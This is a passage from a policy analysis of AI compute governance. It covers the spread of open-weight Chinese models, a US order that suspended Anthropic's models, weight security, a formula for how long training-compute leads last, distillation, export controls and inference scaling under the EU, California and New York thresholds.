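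Other Chinese models have spread in the same way. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) count at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock service, that offer the latest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. American hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick and his co-authors see a contradiction in American policy, because the United States is trying to export the infrastructure on which Chinese models largely spread overseas. China can't produce enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. The remote access rule would not normally prevent this spread, because a host that runs K3 for its own customers isn't renting chips to a Chinese company.

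American companies also build products on these models. Before K3's weights came out, Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a programming company, had used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent and that DoorDash, a delivery company, used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its own open-weight model, Inkling. Removing K3 from every host would not affect products like these, and a regulator would struggle even to list them.

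Moonshot keeps one form of control over K3 through its licence. A company that sells access to models and has had revenue above $20 million over any twelve months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American cloud company has good reason to comply because Moonshot could sue it, but someone secretly running K3 to attack computer systems does not. The licence also gives no such control to the government of the country where Moonshot trained the model.

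Chip controls may have made the release more likely. Chan doesn't think they fully explain why Chinese developers publish their weights, but he says that limited compute makes doing so more attractive. If so, restricting where a company can get chips encourages it to publish weights, which nobody can recall once they have been copied. DeepSeek and Moonshot have other reasons to publish, including influence and publicity, so the size of this effect is unknown.

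The shortage continued after the release. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* described a search that was mainly for chips to run models, though Moonshot also asked about training clusters. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted that American law did not then restrict such rentals. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.)

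Bloomberg also obtained financing documents for an August deal under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% more than the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. At the usual eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 chips, far too few to have trained K3 in a few months but enough to run four copies of it at the recommended size. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was ready to pay four and a half times what any American host could pay to run the same models.

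### Closed models

A developer can still switch off a closed model, and the US government in effect forced Anthropic to do so a month before K3 appeared. On 12 June 2026, it ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

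Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. and concluded that it could comply only by disabling both Fable and Mythos for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It disabled them late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. As the company understood it, the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic said that the flaws found using the bypass were minor and that other public models could find them too. The order cut off hundreds of millions of people from both models within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have shut down only Anthropic's own service.

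Like the halt order a government could give OpenAI, this order worked through the company, so the location of its machines made no difference. Location matters more when a government can't get the developer to cooperate, or when someone wants the weights themselves. Suppose the Brazilian developer from the earlier example has trained its model in Norway, keeps it closed, and serves it from data centres in Norway and Singapore. Norway can shut down the Norwegian site, but the Singapore site can still serve customers. To stop the model completely, governments would have to act at both sites or persuade Brazil to act against the developer.

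Someone who wants to take the model needs access to only one of the sites that host it. Norway could seize the machines, and a thief could break into whichever data centre had the weaker security. Encryption helps, because someone who takes the disks may still lack the key, but the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Each extra country where a developer hosts its model therefore makes it harder to switch off and easier to steal.

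A thief also has to get the file out. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy out a closed model the size of K3 in 21 minutes. If the site limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take two weeks, giving the guards much more time to notice. The training site needs this protection first, because the weights are created there and developers save intermediate versions throughout a run. Once the developer has moved the model elsewhere and deleted everything at the training site, securing that site no longer helps protect the weights.

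| Aim | Closed model in service | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all use | Order the developer to switch it off | Impossible once others have copies |
| Stop use at one site | Order the host to stop, or cut the power | The same, but users can change hosts or run their own copy |
| Get the weights | Seize or steal them from a site that holds them | Download them |
| Correct a dangerous fault | The developer changes the model for every user | The developer publishes a new version, but the old one stays available |

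The copying argument is thus much weaker for closed models, though hosting sites usually matter more than the training site. A single theft would also be enough to copy a closed model. The developer might not find out, and the thief might keep the copy secret, so a government could not assume that the developer's list of the model's locations was complete.

### Acting before the copies exist

Supporters of location control reply that it is meant to prevent or delay a model, not to recall one, so a government that wanted to keep K3 out of circulation had to act before Moonshot finished training it. This reply is strongest when a government has power over the chips but not over the developer. The United States can't prohibit Moonshot from publishing weights, so controlling the supply and use of American chips is one of its few ways to affect what Moonshot releases.

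That control would have had to cover a lot of chips to stop K3. A GB200 performs about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H200, so the work of 3,000 GB200s, the top of Unemployment Labs' best estimate, would take about 7,600 H200s in the same two to three months. If the Alibaba cluster had 20,000 H200s, Moonshot could have trained K3 on fewer than half of them, without any Blackwells, and cutting off Thailand alone might have caused no delay. But if Alibaba's chips were H20s, which have about a sixth of the H200's power, the full cluster would have needed roughly five to seven months. Alibaba and Bloomberg's sources disagree about the type of chip, and how much a stricter control on Blackwells could have achieved depends on which of them is right.

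A regulator would also have had to identify the run in advance. Even if Moonshot had used all 20,000 chips, and all were H200s, they would have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for the former American reporting requirement. The chips would also be only about one in 850 of the world's H100-equivalents, by Stanford HAI's count. A location control strict enough to catch K3 would have to include many smaller clusters and reach many more countries than one aimed at the largest American runs.

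The claim that training happens only once is true of K3, but Moonshot is already planning K4. The Information reported that K4 would be significantly larger and that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwells to train it. A copy of K3 gives its owner K3's current abilities, but not the training data or chips needed to produce a successor. Chip supply can therefore still affect when K4 appears, even though every copy of K3 is out of reach. Smaller improvements are harder to prevent. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, from November, starts from the same random numbers as K3, and Unemployment Labs think it may be K3 with further post-training. Anyone who has downloaded K3 can also retrain it wherever they like, with far fewer chips than Moonshot needed to make it.

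## How long a lead in training compute lasts

The value of delaying a model such as K4 depends partly on how long the delay lasts, and a simple formula gives a first estimate.

### A formula for catching up

Suppose the leading developer has just trained a model with *R* times as much compute as a rival can use. Two trends help the rival match it. Researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. The rival also gets more chips, so its compute grows by a factor of *g* each year.

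If the leader's model took C operations, a model of the same ability will take C/aᵗ after *t* years. By then the rival can perform (C/R) × gᵗ. It catches up when the two amounts are equal, which is when (a × g)ᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R ÷ (ln a + ln g)

With *R* = 10, *a* = 3 and *g* = 2, the rival needs 1.29 years, or about 15 months. With *R* = 2 it needs under five months.

With these values, each doubling of *R* adds 4.6 months. A control that halves a rival's compute therefore delays that rival by 4.6 months, whether it started with half the leader's compute or a hundredth.

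The formula gives the time a rival needs to match today's leading model, but the leader will have a better model by then. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, get more from the same budget. If both developers' compute doubles every year, the rival stays 15 months behind. If the leader's compute quadruples every year while the rival's only doubles, *R* also doubles every year, and the time needed to match the leader's newest model grows by 4.6 months a year.

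### Estimates of the two rates

Estimates of *a*, the factor by which the compute needed to train a given model falls each year, vary widely. A common figure is 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates it with a model that needed 10,000 H100s in one year and would need about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

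MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. For each of several ability levels, MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, then used the slope of a line through them to measure how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× per year, but the median is only 16×. This method suits the question well because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. However, each line is based on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that such lines have sometimes produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year.

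The value of *a* may also differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If improvements generally work better at larger scale, a chip control slows a developer both by limiting its compute and by reducing what it gains from those improvements. However, the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

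The other rate, *g*, is the growth in a developer's spending multiplied by the growth in the compute each dollar buys. Each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute every year, so a developer that raises its budget by half every year has a *g* of roughly 2. The leaders are growing faster than that, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A Chinese developer that loses its overseas chips and can't replace them could have a *g* of 1, or less for a while.

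The table gives the catch-up time in months for several values.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | *R* = 2, *g* = 2 | *R* = 10, *g* = 2 | *R* = 10, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Chip controls work by raising *R* or lowering *g*, so the last two columns show what a government gains by freezing a rival's compute. The freeze adds about ten months to the lead if *a* is 3, but less than three months if *a* is 10. Faster progress in algorithms and data therefore shortens the lead and reduces how much chip controls can extend it.

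Any control with a fixed threshold has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 400 times as much compute as a customer just below the remote access rule's limit can use in 90 days. If *a* is 3, such a customer could train an equally capable model after about five and a half years, or after a little over two and a half years if *a* is 10. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

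### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured the gap directly, mostly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. They check when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

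Two groups have measured cyber abilities separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October comparison in which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an earlier test that used short exercises and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones.

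| Measure | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| General scores, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 |
| Cyber tests, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 |

The shortest of these gaps are hard to reconcile with the formula. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Making up a tenfold disadvantage in three months would require *a* × *g* to be 10,000 a year. Even MIRI's 60 multiplied by Anthropic's fourfold growth gives only 240. Either the true gap is longer or the followers have help that the formula leaves out, and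 there is evidence for both.

The private benchmarks suggest a longer gap. Training on questions like those in public tests raises a model's scores more than its usefulness. The LessWrong post suggests that developers of open models do more of this, and that the gap on real work is even larger. Its figure of eight to ten months is close to the nine months the formula gives for *R* = 10, *a* = 10 and *g* = 2. But the private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

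Unreleased models also make the measured gap shorter than the real one. METR estimated in early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, so a three-month gap between released models could mean the leaders were five months ahead. Followers may have unreleased models too, though a company that publishes its weights to attract users has less reason to delay a release. If a leader holds back a model for more safety work, the measured gap narrows even though the follower has made no progress.

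The gap between open and closed models depends partly on which companies choose to publish their weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of compute alone either. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's. Yet Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so it can't be short of compute in the way Moonshot is.

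All of these figures describe gaps that followers have already closed. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' cyber ability in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### Distillation

The main help the formula leaves out is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model learns from good solutions that the stronger one may have found only after a lot of trial and error.

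Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was a narrow model, and the evidence for general ones is patchier. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times but probably not by ten. In the formula, a fourfold saving cuts *R* from 10 to 2.5, and with *a* = 3 and *g* = 2 the catch-up time falls from 15 months to six. Estimates of *a* based on past models may already include some of this saving, so combining a fourfold saving with MIRI's figure of 60 risks counting some of it twice.

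Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

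Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about four billion were enough to distil R1. The White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation. Even if it is true, distillation from Fable can explain only part of K3's ability. K3's final training run probably took two to three months, and Fable 5 was still new in mid-June, about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the later stages of training, but hardly in the bulk of it. It could have used answers from older Claude models earlier.

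Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which the leader provides by deploying it. A government can therefore keep every advanced chip out of a rival's country and still lose part of its lead to distillation. The leader can protect its lead by closing suspicious accounts, limiting what its service reveals, or keeping its best model to itself, and none of these measures depends on where anyone trains a model.

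Recent reporting suggests that safeguards against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying on their models to keep up.

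### What export controls have changed

Chinese developers say a chip shortage is slowing them down. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. The shortage also affects existing users. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, reports that DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who don't pay.

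The clearest forecast of a delay comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it normally leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The sources are anonymous, and the forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which the remote access rule may not achieve. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 for the same reason. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, by the company's account, matches models three or four times its size. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such efficiency gains.

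Chinese chips are a partial substitute. Meituan, a delivery and local services company, trained its model LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. That works out to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, equal to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Fifty thousand of those chips would need about 33 days to train the model. Cunningham concludes that Meituan's account is technically feasible, though the company has not published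 how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran.

LongCat shows that large training runs are still possible in China despite the controls. But outside benchmarks put it level with some of the American companies' cheaper models, so it isn't evidence that China can match the leaders this way. Cunningham estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a recent Huawei chip. A run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s.

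Six extra weeks is a short delay, but the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute a developer needs for a new model. The rest goes on experiments, smaller trial versions and post-training. Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 of the newest Huawei chips, available for much of a year, could support a whole programme on K3's scale. Few Chinese developers could get that many. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors, in leaked remarks, that his company's allocation was roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important training.

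Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions also give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development. That effect will probably be slow because Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

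The effect of relaxing the controls is easier to estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so three million more would multiply its compute by 2.5. If every Chinese developer's compute grew in proportion, the formula implies that they would catch up about six months sooner with *a* = 3 and *g* = 2, or about four months sooner with *a* = 10.

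It is much harder to say how much of the existing gap is due to the controls. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But the controls began in October 2022, so these data don't show how large the gap was before them. Chinese companies could also partly get around the controls, and the gap reflects differences in money, talent and access to American models as well.

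It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. The LessWrong post finds that it has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while AISI finds that the gap in cyber ability shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The November rule is a better test because it closes the largest legal loophole, but models trained entirely under it won't appear until 2027. If Moonshot's next release is late, better safeguards against distillation could also explain the delay.

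### Using the time

A six-month delay does little good unless someone uses it. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period after a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability and before malicious or careless people get it. They expect leading developers to discover most such abilities first because those developers have the most compute. During the critical period, the leaders can test for the ability, warn governments, and use their better models to build defences against the weaker models that will follow.

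Defences do not have to involve AI. Bernardi and colleagues call this approach adaptation, and divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. They apply it to terrorist attacks that use AI against infrastructure such as a power grid. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and includes better tools for detecting and blocking intrusions. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, with spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. They compare this to road safety, where speed limits and public campaigns reduced pedestrian deaths without restricting the development of cars.

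In cybersecurity, a lead of six or seven months is long enough to put some useful defenses in place. Programmers who fix a flaw in open-source software often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by sending out fixes sooner, which takes much less than six months. Replacing old control systems in hospitals or power stations takes years, so a lead of this length doesn't help much there.

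Biological attacks may be harder still to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. They suggest physical defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. They also think that some abilities may favour attackers so heavily that governments should stop those abilities from spreading at all. In that case, a delay helps only temporarily unless governments can keep extending it.

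The critical period also ends as soon as anyone publishes or steals the model's weights, even if followers have too few chips to train such a model. Chip controls can therefore lengthen the period only when followers have to train their own model to gain the ability. This is one reason Pilz and colleagues recommend that leaders give trusted researchers controlled access to their most advanced models instead of publishing them.

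A pause in training would use up the same lead. If the leaders stopped while a follower with a tenth of their compute carried on, the follower would match their last model in about 15 months with *a* = 3 and *g* = 2, or about nine months with *a* = 10. The leaders could spend that time on safety research. To pause for longer without losing the lead, they would need the follower to stop too, or a government that could keep cutting the follower's compute.

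## Computing power spent after training

The catch-up formula compares developers only by their training compute, but a follower can also narrow the gap by using more compute each time it runs its model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. With this kind of inference scaling, part of a model's ability depends on the chips that run it, which may be in a different country from the chips that trained it.

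### How extra inference improves answers

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it applies more computation to a problem by producing more tokens. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break the problem into parts and correct its mistakes. A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. This works particularly well in mathematics and programming, where software can often check which answers are right.

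OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning during training and with more inference on each question. Older models gained little from extra inference, and Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with changing that. Developers therefore still have to train a model to use extra inference well.

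### The exchange rate between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute by spending one to two orders of magnitude more on inference. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offered a rule of thumb based on this kind of research in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

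effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same rule, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 27 times as much inference.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for this trade in published test results. The work was part of a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team, which has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If inference were a cheap substitute for training, a developer could obey that limit and still build the kind of model the limit is meant to prevent.

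The analysis combines scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands by training compute, averaged the ten best results at each level of token use, and drew a curve for each band. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70% on it, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

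That is a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The post gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a ratio of 25. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the corrected one means that less inference is needed to substitute for training. If the rate held over three orders of magnitude, a 10²⁴ FLOP model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model, compared with about 16,000 times at the post's rate.

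Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model does more computation per token. A common scaling rule implies that a model trained with ten times the compute should have about three times as many parameters. If the models in the comparison followed that rule, the weaker ones used only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the stronger ones to get the same score.

But the trade has a limit. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use. A developer that has reached this plateau has to train a better model to raise scores further. On most tasks, extra tokens probably couldn't make a 10²⁴ FLOP model match one trained with 1,000 times as much compute.

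Gains from extra inference level off at different points for different tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison used only two levels of reasoning effort per model, but the larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests. For the long, difficult tasks that worry regulators most, extra inference may therefore be a poor substitute for training.

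Newer models can generally use more tokens before they reach the plateau, and repeated sampling, which the analysis did not cover, might raise the plateau further. OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Each model has a limit, but a regulator can't assume that later models will have the same one.

### Extra inference in deployment

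Ord distinguishes between developers using the extra inference to serve users and using it to train better models. He revised his account later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

In the deployment case, training grows slowly and most new compute goes into answering requests. This weakens compute thresholds, because a model can stay below one and still perform like a model above it. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research, a product that spends a long time investigating a question, might already have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

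Inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how each customer uses the model, so if a threshold counted both, the same model could be over it for one customer and under it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained for long reasoning. He accepts that two thresholds would be more complicated and less clear than one.

His first version predicted that inference scaling would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October he thought inference scaling would only complicate this kind of governance, since the largest models also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data support his later view.

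Open-weight models become less important in the deployment case. A free download saves the user the cost of training, but that saving matters less if most of the cost is in running the model. The same is true of stealing a closed model's weights. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical weapon. That person can afford a lot of inference on each question, so more of the freely available models become good enough. This exception may matter more than the general rule to a government worried about catastrophic misuse.

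Large sites also become less necessary, because copies of a model can answer different users from different places. Ord expects this to make advanced models harder to find by watching the biggest data centres. Using more compute per copy also slows a new model's initial spread. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the chips that trained the model can run only 1% as many copies on the day training ends.

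### Extra inference inside the laboratory

In Ord's other case, the developer uses the extra inference to produce training data. A model works on a problem for a long time, software or another model checks the results, and the developer trains the next model on the best answers. The next model learns to give answers of that quality without such long reasoning. The developer can then give the new model extra reasoning time too, and repeat the process.

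Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look further ahead and find better ones. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network further to imitate the search's results. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone reached 3,055 without search, so training had put much of what the search discovered into its weights.

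Go has clear rules and a definite winner, which makes good moves easier to identify than good legal advice or scientific ideas. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made the full cycle work for language models. The inputs to that cycle are getting cheaper, though. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, with the rate varying widely between levels of ability.

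A compute threshold can handle this case more easily, at least on paper, because the EU's total includes compute used to generate training data. But the EU's duties begin only when a model enters the market, so a company could first improve its internal models considerably without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore thinks it would be valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

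The effect on open-weight models is the reverse of the deployment case. Once training has put the extra ability into the weights, anyone who downloads or steals them gets it without having to run long reasoning, so control over the weights before release becomes more important.

Pre-training still works best with chips in one place, but many separate machines can generate the training data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across locations because devices exchange fewer updates. If a run were split between countries, each host government would see only part of it.

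Laboratories now also use a lot of inference for research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. An agent that finds a more efficient training method can improve the next model without adding operations to its training run. This use of inference doesn't fit neatly into either of Ord's cases, and a training threshold largely misses it.

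### Which legal thresholds count inference

The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. None of them counts the compute a host spends answering users.

| Law | Training compute | Whom it reaches | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers that put the model on the EU market | Training, including the generation of training data |
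| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers of such models, with the main duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Original training and later changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers, under terms close to California's | Training |

California's total presumably includes some inference, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate answers. But it leaves out computing power used after the developer finishes the model. Ansari found the same gap in the revoked American executive order and in Britain's non-statutory approach.

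The EU has some room to adapt. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it falls below the compute threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties, also requires them to consider inference compute. Ord thinks California could not switch to a capability threshold under its current law.

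Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU's flexibility will help much in practice. The AI Office has limited staff and can't examine every general-purpose model, so it will probably rely on the compute figure to decide where to look. That works while a few companies make all the leading models, but it works less well if many smaller developers can reach a similar level through inference.

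*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes additions to the Code of Practice. Developers would declare the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call to the model, and back the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs. They would also test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, since a test with less reasoning may miss them. In high-risk uses, they would keep the model's full written reasoning for auditors to inspect.

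The testing proposal is the most useful of these. The declaration limits only a single call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task and use far more compute in total. The logs would help less than they seem to, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges.

The paper's main example also shows how hard it is to cover open-weight models. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But because DeepSeek published R1's weights, it can't limit how much computing power people use when they run their own copies. For such models, Caparelli Piochi asks only for a disclosure in the documentation.

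### How compute divides between training and use

The importance of this gap depends on how much compute goes into inference, and estimates vary widely. The best-documented figures cover single companies. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports much smaller inference bills for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

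Industry-wide figures are less reliable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that training recently needed nearly 70% of AI data centre capacity, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) also describes inference as a minority of AI's energy use. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training to inference. AlgeriaTech News cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the two were evenly split in 2025, and a projection that inference would take two-thirds in 2026.

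| Estimate | Training or R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|
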